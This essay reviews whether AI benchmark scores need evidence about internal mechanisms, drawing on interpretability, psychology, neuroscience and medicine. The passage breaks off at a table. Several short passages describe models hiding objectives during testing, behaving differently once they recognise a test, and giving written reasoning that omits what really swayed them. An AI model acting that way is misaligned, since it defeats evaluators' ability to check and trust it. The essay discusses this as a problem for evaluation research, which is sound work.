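# Do behavioural AI benchmarks need evidence about internal mechanisms?

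## What benchmarks measure and what counts as mechanistic evidence

A behavioural benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which evaluators score an AI system by its outputs alone. GSM8K, a widely used example, consists of grade-school mathematics word problems. The system writes a short answer to each, and its score is the share of answers that exactly match the stored solutions. Large language models are neural networks that learn to produce text from very large collections of it, and most evidence about what they can do comes from tests of this kind.

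A benchmark score doesn't show how a system reached its answers. The field of mechanistic interpretability studies this. Its practitioners measure the numbers inside a trained network, alter some of them, and observe how the output changes. They are looking for mechanisms, which are arrangements of internal parts and operations that produce a behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether anyone needs to understand a system's mechanisms before crediting it with an ability or releasing it to the public.

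### From a score to a claim

People use the same benchmark score to support claims of very different strength. The weakest claim only reports the result, such as that the system solved 960 of these 1,000 items. An ability claim is stronger because it says the system has a general ability, such as mathematical reasoning, that should also show on problems outside the benchmark. A safety claim is stronger still. It says what the system will do with whatever inputs real users bring, and often what it will never do.

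The larger claims can fail even when the report is true. In an invented example, a hospital tests two models for sorting referral letters into urgent and routine, using 1,000 old letters that consultants have already sorted. Each model agrees with the consultants on 960. One model responds to the symptoms in the letter, while the other responds to the layout, because local doctors happened to send their urgent cases on a one-page form and everything else as ordinary letters. The report is true of both models, but the ability claim is true only of the symptom model, and their identical scores can't distinguish them. The layout model would be useless at a second hospital that doesn't use the form.

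The safety claim may fail even for the symptom model. Perhaps none of the 1,000 letters contained a sentence, added by an anxious relative, that told the software to mark the case as urgent. A missed heart attack also lowers the 96 per cent score only as much as a misfiled sprain does. Retyping the letters could expose the layout model without any need to look inside it, but an evaluator would have no reason to run that test unless they already suspected the form.

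### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this difficulty long before language models existed, because they cannot measure intelligence or personality directly, as they can height. They call such a theoretical quantity a construct, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to the capabilities of language models. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Two checks on it go back to work by Cronbach and Meehl in 1955. Scores on several tests of one ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should not track scores on tests of other abilities just as closely (discriminant validity). For example, four benchmarks of mathematical reasoning should rank models in roughly the same order. These checks detect many problems, but they can miss a flaw common to all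 the tests, because tests that share a flaw can still agree with each other.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles introducing language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences up to 2024, using 29 experts to code them. Of these articles, 78.2 per cent defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but 47.8 per cent of the definitions were contested, typically for concepts such as "harmlessness". Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0 per cent of the articles reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models, and 53.4 per cent gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

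The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper. A difference of a few percentage points would not change the broad finding that, for nearly half of these benchmarks, the designers published no argument for inferring ability from scores.

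Bean and colleagues also examine GSM8K, and their conclusion is a fair example of construct validity in practice. They find it a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but they doubt readings that extend the result from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". They raise a similar point about AIME, a school competition that contestants sit without calculators. The problem-setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well a model performs on larger numbers.

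Discussions of benchmarks often raise three further problems. One is contamination, which means that test items, or close variants of them, were in the model's training text. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, cite evidence that a single copy of a benchmark in the training text can inflate the score. Models did significantly worse on new problems written to resemble GSM8K than on the originals, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 NeurIPS keynote, borrows the term "approximate retrieval" for cases where a model pieces an answer together from similar questions it has seen, without the general ability that the test is meant to assess.

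A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score near the maximum. It then no longer separates them and gives little information about their remaining failures. A saturated coding benchmark does not show that programming is a solved problem.

The layout model is an example of shortcut learning, in which a system gets right answers from a feature that merely accompanies them in the data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. With popular datasets for this task, models could predict the correct label after seeing only one of the two sentences. Since the label depends on how the two sentences relate, something in the wording of the single sentence must have revealed it. However, Srikanth and Rudinger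 later found that models trained on both sentences do not necessarily rely on the one-sentence cue when tested. A shortcut in the data is therefore grounds for suspicion, but showing that a particular model uses it requires a further test.

Mitchell reports an attempt at such a test, in which her group gave three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, puzzles that required inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one. The researchers also asked for the rule in words. When the models produced a correct grid, they stated the intended rule about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for people. In the remaining cases, the models gave a wrong rule or one that fitted the examples but missed the concept. Asking for the rule provides better evidence than accuracy alone, but that evidence still comes from outputs, and the rule a model states may not be the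 one that produced its grid.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for the token at each position, and updates these lists as they pass through a series of layers. The lists are known as the residual stream.

Each layer contains several attention heads, which work side by side, and a feed-forward network. The attention heads move information between positions. For every position, a head computes how much weight to give each position it can draw on, then brings over a weighted mixture of information from them. The feed-forward network works on each position separately. It expands that position's list of numbers into a longer one, applies a simple non-linear function to every entry, and compresses the result. The entries of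 the longer list are the "neurons", or single units, that some researchers study one at a time.

What makes this design convenient to study, as Barez and colleagues explain, is that components add to the stream and do not overwrite it. Apart from some rescaling, the arithmetic of one layer is

stream after the layer = stream before it + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward layer.

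After every layer has done this, the final stream for each token equals its initial list plus everything the heads and feed-forward layers have added. The network computes its next token from that total. A researcher can therefore remove or replace one term in the sum and let the rest of the computation run. Removing an early term alters many later ones, because a head in layer 10, for example, reads a stream that the previous nine layers have already changed. A circuit is a set of components together with the connections through which they carry out one computation.

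### Three levels of evidence

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, sort the evidence about what a model can do into three levels, and they illustrate them with a test that psychologists give to young children. While Maxi is out, someone moves his chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one. Where will he look for it when he comes back?

In a behavioural test, researchers ask the model a question and score its answer. "The blue cupboard" is correct, but the model may have produced it by keeping track of Maxi's belief, by recalling a famous test item, or by following some surface pattern in the story. Varying the story helps narrow down these explanations. For example, if the cupboard doors are transparent, the standard answer is no longer correct.

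At the representational level, researchers ask what information a network's activations contain. They usually train a probe, a small classifier, on those activations. A probe can show that a property, such as where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, can be read from the activations at a given layer, but not that the network uses that property. A sufficiently powerful probe may also learn to solve the task itself.

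Evidence at the mechanistic level requires intervening on the model's internals. An ablation, which switches off a component or replaces its output with an uninformative value, can show that a behaviour depends on that component. A patch, which copies internal values from a run on one input into a run on another, can show that those values are enough to change the answer. Researchers might change the model's representation of Maxi's belief from blue to green and see whether the model says he will look in the green cupboard. If it does, the representation probably helps cause the answer.

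Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance from causal role, because an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. Suppose that ablating one attention head ruins the answers about Maxi. The head might encode his belief, or it might only retrieve his name, or removing it might disrupt the later layers so much that they do everything badly. To choose between these explanations, researchers have to specify in advance which operation the head performs and which further effects should follow.

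Other papers define the categories differently, which affects what evidence they accept. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) proposes behavioural, functional and causal-mechanistic levels, asks researchers to state the level for every headline claim, and rules out treating a probe's accuracy as causal evidence. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, include linear probes among their classes of mechanistic evidence. The narrower usage is safer, so mechanistic evidence here means evidence about which parts of a system produce a behaviour and how, obtained by intervening on the system's internals. A probe alone does not provide this, but it often indicates where to intervene.

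Evidence in this strict sense is scarce. van Duijn and colleagues survey five supposed capacities, from linguistic understanding to self-knowledge and consciousness, and for nearly all of them most of the evidence is behavioural. For language models on their own, they call the mechanistic evidence "growing" only for internal models of the world, and that evidence covers narrow domains such as the state of a game board. They list no mechanistic evidence for agents, meaning models embedded in software that lets them act. One reason for the scarcity is that interventions require access to a model's weights. Most outside researchers therefore work on small models and narrow tasks, while developers who study their own large models produce results that others cannot easily repeat.

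### Three views of what a claim needs

We distinguish three views on the value of mechanistic evidence. The *requirement view* is that a claim about capability or safety is unjustified without mechanistic evidence. The *added-support view* is that mechanistic evidence can strengthen such a claim but is not always necessary. The *behaviour-suffices view* is that well-designed behavioural tests can justify such a claim on their own.

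All three views are about whether a claim is justified, not whether it is true. The hospital's symptom model has its ability whether or not anybody has good reason to think it does. The views also differ in what would count against them. A single capability or safety claim that is well supported by behavioural evidence alone is enough to refute the general form of the requirement view. The behaviour-suffices view faces a problem if there is some kind of claim that no behavioural test could support, however well designed. The added-support view would be wrong if mechanistic evidence were indispensable in every case, or if it never gave anyone a reason to be more or less confident.

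Hardly anyone applies one of these views to every claim. Seth and Sankarapu hold the requirement view for claims that a model has no hidden objectives or does not deceive, because a model that conceals such a property during testing produces the same results as one that lacks it. They consider behavioural evidence sufficient for claims that a capability is present or that bias stays within limits. Barez and colleagues likewise call mechanistic analysis "necessary" only for particular jobs, such as verifying that a capability is absent, and otherwise treat it as a complement to methods that need fewer resources. Lee and colleagues come close to the added-support view. They consider benchmarks informative and think interpretability could deepen them if its own claims met ordinary scientific standards. Supporters of the behaviour-suffices view can cite Mitchell, who describes how psychologists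 use control experiments to learn about the minds of infants and animals, although she herself counts indifference to mechanism among the faults of AI evaluation.

Part of the disagreement is about what an ability is. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) calls systems "behaviorally approximate" when their outputs resemble those of a capable system under benchmark conditions but the systems lack the mechanisms that such outputs require. This definition depends on the assumption that a real ability requires mechanisms of a certain kind. Someone who thinks an ability is just reliable success across a wide enough range of conditions would reject that assumption and ask for a wider range of tests.

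## Arguments for and against requiring a mechanism

The main argument for requiring evidence about mechanisms is that behavioural evidence about an AI system often fits more than one explanation. Philosophers of science call this problem underdetermination.

1. A finite set of test results fits many different mechanisms.
2. Some of these mechanisms would behave differently on inputs that nobody has tested.
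3. Claims about ability and safety are mostly claims about untested inputs.
4. Behavioural results alone therefore cannot settle such claims.

Konigsberg (2026) argues in *Beyond Behavior* that an evaluator can observe a system's output on a benchmark, but not which of the possible mechanisms produced it. A correct answer to a mathematics problem might come from breaking the problem into parts and solving each, from recalling a nearly identical problem in the training text, or from a cue in the format of the question. Konigsberg thinks better benchmarks cannot remove this difficulty, because it affects every evaluation that considers only inputs and outputs.

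### How far the premises hold

Many different mechanisms can produce the same answers on a finite test. For any list of recorded answers, someone can invent a rule that reproduces the list and then gives an absurd answer to the next question. Such contrived rules need not worry an evaluator much, so this point matters only if realistic systems also reach the same results in different ways.

A close fit to human behaviour is weak evidence that a model works as people do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. Centaur is a language model trained further on more than ten million choices from psychological experiments. It predicts human choices well, and its developers offer it as a candidate for a unified theory of human cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues took one standard experiment on learning from reward and gave other language models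 only information about how the task was structured. These models fitted the human choices about as well as Centaur did, and in some comparisons the difference was not statistically significant.

Mechanisms that give the same outputs on a test may also give the same outputs everywhere else. Two programs for multiplying whole numbers can follow quite different procedures and still return the same product for every pair, so we can say what either program can do without knowing which one is running. Underdetermination is a problem only when the candidate mechanisms give different outputs on inputs that matter to somebody. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe such a case. CLIP, a model that learned to match images with the text that accompanied them on the internet, classified an apple as a phone when researchers stuck a paper label reading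 "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability testing had given no warning, presumably because few fruit in the test images carried misleading labels.

Whether test results support a claim about untested inputs depends on how far those inputs may differ from the tested ones. In the invented hospital example, a model agreed with the consultants on 960 of 1,000 letters. If those letters were a random sample of the ones the hospital receives, and the mix of letters stays the same, the usual 95 per cent interval for the model's long-run agreement is about 94.8 to 97.2 per cent. Calculating this interval requires no evidence about mechanism, so it holds for both the layout model and the symptom model. The interval is all the manager needs for that hospital and that kind of letter, but it stops holding once the letters come from somewhere else or the local doctors redesign their form.

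Sampling is much less helpful with rare failures. If a system gets through *n* independent random trials without failing, an evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Three thousand clean trials thus rule out failure rates above about one in a thousand, so a service with a million requests a day could still fail a thousand times daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean trials. These bounds apply only if real requests resemble those in the trials, and an attacker will choose requests that don't. No sample can show that a system will *never* do something, and Kästner and Crook add that exhaustive testing is often infeasible because there are too many possible inputs.

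The premises therefore support the conclusion for broad claims and for claims about rare failures, but much less for narrow ones. The conclusion that behaviour alone does not settle a claim is still weaker than the view that mechanistic evidence is necessary. People are often justified in believing things that their evidence doesn't strictly settle. The stronger view also assumes that mechanistic evidence can settle what behaviour leaves open, and that nothing else can. Both assumptions are open to doubt. Experiments on a network's internals also use a finite set of inputs, and more than one circuit may fit their results. Knowledge of the training data, human checks on the outputs, and a wider range of behavioural tests can also support a claim.

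### What more varied tests can do

Konigsberg's own examples show how much a well-chosen behavioural test can reveal. Researchers added an irrelevant sentence to grade-school mathematics problems, such as a remark about books on a shelf in a problem about the price of apples. The correct answers stayed the same, but the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and other models of its time fell, in some conditions by more than 20 percentage points. This was a better test than the original benchmark, but it was still behavioural, because the researchers changed only the question and scored only the answer. Konigsberg instead takes it as a move beyond the behavioural framework. He also considers the drop "inconsistent with genuine reasoning", which seems too strong, since people who can do arithmetic also make mistakes when a problem includes irrelevant details.

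Psychologists have inferred a good deal about mental processes from behaviour, as in two experiments that involved no measurement of the brain. Konigsberg describes a 1971 experiment in which Shepard and Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of block figures and asked whether both showed the same object. Answers took about one second longer for every 60 degrees that one figure was turned from the other. A person comparing lists of features would have no reason to slow down in that pattern, so the timing suggested that people were turning an image in their heads. In 1958 Berko showed children a made-up creature called a "wug", then two of them, and the children said "wugs", a plural they could not have memorised because they had never heard the word.

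There is some evidence that varied tests help with AI systems too. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) reports an experiment with 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, trained with different random seeds to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. All 100 had similar accuracy on reviews like those in their training data. The researchers then ran suites of tests for eight more specific skills and used the results to predict how each model would do on reviews from other domains. The results were a strong signal of how well the models generalised, although models that did better on some skills generalised worse. This was an exploratory study of one simple task, but it shows that behavioural tests can distinguish models with nearly equal benchmark scores.

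Evaluators can also examine behaviour beyond the final answer. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that full records of models working through saturated benchmarks still contain information about their capabilities. In some domains, this information appeared in the models' written reasoning and tool use but not in their messages. Written reasoning is itself an output, though, and can mislead. In work that Konigsberg cites, researchers hinted to models that a professor favoured a particular answer. The hint influenced the models' choices, but their written reasoning gave other reasons and did not mention it.

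Evaluators still have to think of the right test. Once researchers suspect that CLIP reads labels, they can check with pen and paper, but they might have tried many other things first. Kästner and Crook report that work on CLIP's internals found units that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, and that this made its reaction to labels easy to explain and predict. Evaluators can use such knowledge of a mechanism to decide where to look, then confirm the failure with a behavioural test. This supports the added-support view more directly than the requirement view, because a tester with a good enough hunch could have found the same failure without studying the model's internals.

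### Block's look-up machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block asks whether two systems that behave alike on every possible input, tested or not, could still differ in intelligence. By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than someone else. He argues against an improved version of the Turing test. In the Turing test, a machine passes if a judge who exchanges typed messages with it cannot tell it from a person. Under the improved version, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

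Block describes a machine that has this capacity but doesn't think. Only finitely many strings of letters can be typed in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. A huge team of programmers lists every such conversation in which one side's contributions are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might imagine how one particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would answer. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and prints the second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine repeats the process with the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and it continues this way for the rest of the hour. Its replies would all be sensible, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand.

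Block uses a chess example to answer the objection that this merely redefines intelligence. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, taking white against one and black against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so they are playing each other. Anyone who discovers the trick stops regarding his games as evidence that he is brilliant at chess. The ordinary concept of intelligence already includes a distinction between intelligent performances and copies of someone else's.

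Block claims only that some kinds of processing, such as looking up stored replies, rule out intelligence. He accepts that a mind need not work like a human one. He imagines Martians who trade, write and make films much as people do but process information very differently, and says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent.

Nobody could build Block's machine. If the judge made only 20 remarks and chose each from only 100 sentences, the programmers would have to prepare for 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, different conversations. A language model has far fewer stored numbers than that, so it can't be a look-up table for open conversation, although it may still recall answers to particular well-known questions. Block's argument is about the concept of intelligence, so it doesn't depend on whether his machine is practical. But its bearing on evaluation is limited, because it gives no reason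 to think that any actual system resembles the machine.

More importantly, Block accepts that his machine has the capacity to reply sensibly, but denies that it thinks. Someone who wants to know whether a system can carry on a conversation for an hour could find out from its behaviour, and a diagram of the machine would tell them nothing more about its future replies. Block's case is therefore an argument against inferring *intelligence* from behaviour alone, but not against inferring capability.

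### Capability as a disposition to succeed

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that, roughly, a model has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they do not assume that a model is an agent with aims. They develop the definition by considering what it must allow for, using the example of Kevin, a man who claims he can tell Ming vases from forgeries.

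Kevin has to be reliable, because he might get one vase right by luck, just as a program that printed random words would occasionally print a correct answer. He may also have the ability and fail to show it because the room is dark or he is distracted. Language models likewise do better or worse with different prompts, so a poor result may reflect the prompt more than the model. Kevin's successes also must not be a coincidence. He may have seen all the vases in the test before, or he may sort them by their condition when the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a user who tells a model to answer "57" to whatever comes next, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model's answer is correct but isn't evidence that it can add.

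Ruling out coincidental success need not make mechanism part of capability. Kevin's memory is inadequate because it would let him down on a vase he hadn't seen. If he had memorised every Ming vase there is, Harding and Sharadin think we could fairly say that he *could* detect forgeries, by an unusual method. By the same reasoning, Block's machine can hold a conversation. The mechanism is evidence for a capability because it helps to predict whether success would continue, but the capability itself consists in that continued success. Harding and Sharadin allow that some tasks partly concern a system's internal states. For instance, evaluators who define a task as tracking someone's beliefs could count a model as successful only if it represents those beliefs.

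This account also explains why it takes more evidence to show that a model lacks an ability than to show that it has one. Evaluators can show that a model has an ability by finding conditions in which it does the task reliably and not by coincidence, but to show that the ability is absent they have to rule out every prompt or other method that might draw it out. Earlier tests may have missed a jailbreak, for example, which is a prompt that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. For harmful abilities, a single success may be worrying enough. This is presumably why Barez and colleagues make an exception for verifying that a capability is absent.

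### The case for looking inside

The case for requiring a mechanism looks stronger if people want to know more than what a system can do. In *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, the philosopher Raphaël Millière argues that there are hard limits on what anyone can infer about intelligence from behaviour, and that demonstrating intelligence requires uncovering the mechanisms behind the behaviour. He is particularly concerned that companies present high scores as proof of intelligence. He connects this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people start aiming at it. A developer who trains a model to raise its benchmark score may well raise it in ways that have little to do with the ability.

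Konigsberg bases a longer version of this argument on the history of psychology. From 1913 until the late 1950s, many psychologists accepted only observable behaviour as evidence and excluded mental processes from science. In his view, this made their work rigorous but left them unable to explain how children learn language or how people plan. He thinks AI evaluation inherited a similar restriction from Alan Turing, who in 1950 replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether they can pass for a person. Konigsberg wants researchers to provide separate evidence whenever they infer from a score, such as 86 per cent on a broad knowledge test, that a model "understands language".

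Much of the evidence he asks for is not mechanistic in the strict sense. He recommends intervening on a model's internals, but also altering inputs, testing whether learning in one area carries over to another, and following how abilities develop during training. One proposal is to compare problems that have a familiar structure and new content with problems that have a new structure and familiar content. He suggests that a model that reasons should do better on the first kind, and a model that memorises on the second. His prediction about memorising is doubtful, since an answer recalled from an old problem will usually be wrong for a new one that merely mentions the same things. Still, the proposal shows that he is asking for evidence about process, which researchers may obtain without examining the model's internals.

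Konigsberg also accepts that an engineer may need to know only *that* a system works, as long as it is used under the conditions in which it was tested. He worries about its use outside those conditions. A diagnostic tool that matches patients to earlier cases may fail on a new combination of symptoms, whereas one that works out what the symptoms mean together might cope. This is the underdetermination argument again. It justifies concern about the new combination, but it doesn't establish whether a hospital should study the tool's circuits or collect more unusual cases.

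### Why some researchers put behaviour first

Neuroscientists have a similar disagreement, though they agree that brain mechanisms are worth studying. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues argue that their field has come to rely too heavily on new tools for recording from and manipulating neurons. They think careful studies of behaviour should come first in most cases, because a researcher who hasn't worked out what an animal is doing cannot tell what its neurons contribute. Different circuits can produce the same behaviour, and one circuit can take part in several behaviours.

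David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. He thought the procedure was much harder to work out from the parts than from an analysis of the problem. He wrote that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons was like trying to understand a bird's flight by studying only feathers.

Krakauer and colleagues give two examples in which detailed information about the parts did not lead to understanding. Neuroscientists know every neuron and connection in the roundworm *C. elegans*, but cannot fully explain how these produce its behaviour. And when Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience techniques to a microprocessor running three old video games, the results could not explain how it worked, even though engineers already knew the answer. Konigsberg considers it an advantage that AI researchers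 can inspect everything inside a network, but the microprocessor example suggests that this access does not guarantee understanding, since Jonas and Kording could inspect the whole processor too.

Another example is mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another do the same. Some researchers concluded that the watching monkey understands the other's intention. Krakauer and colleagues reply that no separate behavioural experiment had shown this understanding, so these researchers were mistaking an interpretation for a result. The same applies to a language model answering the question about Maxi's chocolate. A component that tracks Maxi's belief about the chocolate's location explains how the model understands beliefs only if behavioural tests have shown that the model understands them.

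Yael Niv, in *The Primacy of Behavioral Research for Understanding the Brain* (2021), goes further, arguing that a well-designed behavioural experiment can often constrain theories of a mechanism better than expensive neural measurements can. Neither she nor Krakauer and colleagues say that behaviour is enough for every purpose. Krakauer and colleagues hold that researchers test causes by intervening on neurons. They argue that researchers should first study behaviour to find out what needs explaining, and then use interventions to test the explanation, which fits the added-support view well.

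Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, is more doubtful about the whole search for mechanisms. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he compares AI models with weather systems. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and he sees no reason to expect that researchers will understand a large network through its smallest parts. The network's weights may take up terabytes, while a usable explanation has to be short. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, developers could presumably have built a much simpler model. A short explanation will leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

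Hendrycks's article also reviews the field's record and concludes that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". In one study, researchers spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, used for a particular task, but these components did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity down into a few features at a time, after the method did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

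That verdict is hard to reconcile with CLIP, where studying the internals did make a failure easy to predict. The argument about length is also less decisive for narrow explanations, since explaining why a model confuses labelled apples with phones doesn't require a summary of the whole model. Guaranteeing that the model contains no dangerous behaviour at all would come much closer to requiring one. Hendrycks's argument is therefore strongest against the most ambitious safety claims, which are also the ones for which behavioural testing does worst. He favours representation engineering, in which researchers find patterns of activity across many neurons and then amplify or suppress them. This method intervenes on a model's internals, so he isn't recommending that researchers rely on behaviour alone, and his disagreement is largely about the scale at which to study the internals.

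### Evidence of mechanism in medicine

Medicine has a longer history of handling treatments that doctors only partly understand. In *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007), Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argue that establishing a causal claim in medicine typically takes both evidence of correlation, meaning that the supposed cause makes a difference to how often the effect occurs, and evidence that some mechanism connects the two. Philosophers now call this the Russo-Williamson thesis.

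Evidence of correlation and evidence of mechanism make up for each other's weaknesses. A correlation may be due to bias or a hidden common cause, and a plausible mechanism makes these explanations less likely. But a drug with a known mechanism may have other effects that cancel out its benefit, and comparing patients who took it with patients who didn't can reveal this. The thesis requires only evidence that a suitable mechanism exists, not a complete description of it.

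The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows what can happen when doctors rely on a mechanism too early. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had survived a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produced extra beats. Some drugs suppressed these beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives, and doctors prescribed them widely. The trial tested this expectation in patients whose extra beats had already responded to the treatment. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Debra Echt and colleagues, 1991) reported the results for two of the drugs. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5 per cent).

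The doctors correctly believed that the drugs suppressed the extra beats, but wrongly assumed that this would prevent deaths. This doesn't refute the Russo-Williamson thesis, which requires evidence of both a mechanism and an effect, because the doctors never had evidence that the drugs reduced deaths. It does count against relying on evidence of a mechanism alone. An AI researcher could make a similar mistake by finding a component that contributes to harmful answers, switching it off, and assuming that the model is now safe. Even if the intervention disabled the component as intended, it could have made the model's overall behaviour worse, and only tests of that behaviour would show this.

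Psychiatrists prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder and anaesthetists put patients to sleep every day, although nobody has a complete account of how either treatment works. The justification for both comes mostly from outcomes in very large numbers of patients. Doctors also check the level of lithium in the blood, because the dangerous dose is not far above the useful one, and anaesthetists monitor patients throughout an operation. So responsible use does not require a full account of the mechanism, at least where outcomes are well known and someone can step in when things go wrong.

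Drug trials are only partly comparable to AI benchmarks. A drug trial is meant to find out whether the drug caused the recovery, whereas nobody doubts that a language model caused its own answers. The main uncertainty about the model is whether its success will carry over to new conditions. Doctors face that problem when they give a drug to patients unlike those in the trial. Knowing how the drug works can help them judge which differences between patients are likely to matter.

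### Trusting people without brain scans

*Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved*, a 2026 position paper that also reports a small pilot on predicting model behaviour, argues that insisting on mechanistic understanding of AI is a double standard. Employers and licensing bodies let people do dangerous work on the basis of how they behave, without scanning their brains, and doctors use lithium and anaesthesia on the basis of their observed effects. The paper attributes the double standard to human exceptionalism, the belief that humans are a special case.

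This is a good objection to anyone who demands a *complete* mechanism before using an AI system. It is weaker against Seth and Sankarapu, who require mechanistic evidence only for particular claims, such as that a model has no hidden objectives. Behaviour is also such good evidence about people because, as Konigsberg points out, it always comes with other evidence. When someone says that they are in pain, a listener also knows that the speaker has a nervous system like the listener's own, grew up learning what pain is, and has a body that can be injured. He makes the point about inner states, but it applies to abilities as well. An examiner who passes a learner driver after a single test can assume that the driver also sees pedestrians in unusual clothes and wants to avoid hitting them. The test doesn't check for either because both are true of nearly everyone who can pass it. For an AI system,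 there is no comparable population of similar drivers to support that assumption.

The position paper partly answers this by citing evidence that brains and language models share principles of computation, including a correlation of 0.79 between the two for predicting the next word. It also argues that systems posing the same problems of explanation should meet the same standards. But the correlation doesn't show that the two work in the same way. Da Pelo and colleagues found that models without Centaur's special training could also match human brain activity closely, and they note that the similarity may arise simply because people and models are doing the same task. Even if brains and models did process sentences similarly, that would be little evidence that a model shares the other things people take for granted in each other.

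A track record can replace some of this background knowledge. If a model has read ten million referral letters under supervision and its errors are known, a hospital may have better evidence about it than about a newly qualified doctor. Evaluators can also run the same model thousands of times from the same starting point, changing one word at a time, which nobody could do with a person. However, some of the track record may no longer apply once the developer retrains the model. And if every hospital uses the same model, they all share its flaws, whereas different doctors make different mistakes.

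A proposal from Warwick Business School is to question AI systems as people question each other, on the grounds that people often invent reasons for what they did and others cope by challenging them. Under this "interactive explainability", a user asks what the system would say if an assumption changed, points out contradictions, and checks whether its answers stay consistent. This should catch many errors that a single question would miss. But it tests only for consistency, and a system can give consistent answers that have little to do with how it reached its decision.

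Training makes this problem worse. Developers commonly use human ratings to train language models to give more of the answers that raters prefer. Konigsberg objects that raters prefer answers that *appear* thoughtful, and that evaluators may then take the same appearance as evidence of thought. Benchmarks have a similar weakness when their questions appear in a model's training data. People cram for examinations too, but training shapes a model far more thoroughly, and may produce the behaviour that evaluators rely on without the wider abilities that usually accompany it in people. New questions can expose some of these gaps, but they are less useful if a model has learned to recognise tests and behaves differently outside them, because it will also behave well on more questions of the same kind.

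## Lesion experiments on brains, small networks and language models

Neurologists drew conclusions from brain damage long before anyone could switch off part of a neural network. In 1861, the French surgeon Paul Broca described a man who could say almost nothing but still seemed to understand other people. After the man died, Broca found damage in his left frontal lobe. In 1874, the German physician Carl Wernicke described patients who spoke fluently but made little sense, and who understood others poorly. Their damage was further back, in the left temporal lobe. Doctors call a language disorder caused by brain damage an aphasia, and still name two types after Broca and Wernicke.

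If damage to one part of a brain takes away an ability, that part was probably necessary for it. Ablating a component of a neural network relies on the same reasoning, but the experiment is better controlled. A stroke destroys whatever tissue the blocked vessel supplied, and neurologists can rarely test the patient beforehand. With a network, researchers can choose the component, test the same network before and after, and put the component back.

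### Single and double dissociations

A lesion that impairs one task but largely spares another produces a single dissociation. In a hypothetical example, a language model answers 99 per cent of simple grammar questions and 92 per cent of long sums correctly. After researchers ablate one component, the grammar score falls to 90 per cent and the sums score to 43 per cent. They might conclude that the component does arithmetic.

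The sums may simply be harder. Suppose that a grammar question takes one step and a sum takes eight, that each step succeeds with probability *p*, and that an answer is correct only if every step succeeds. The expected score is then *p* for grammar and *p*⁸ for sums. If *p* is 0.99 in the intact model, the expected scores are 99 per cent for grammar and about 92 per cent for sums. If the lesion makes every step slightly less reliable, lowering *p* to 0.90, they fall to 90 per cent and about 43 per cent. These are the scores the researchers found, although the damage in this example is not specific to arithmetic.

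A second lesion can rule this explanation out:

| | Grammar questions | Long sums |
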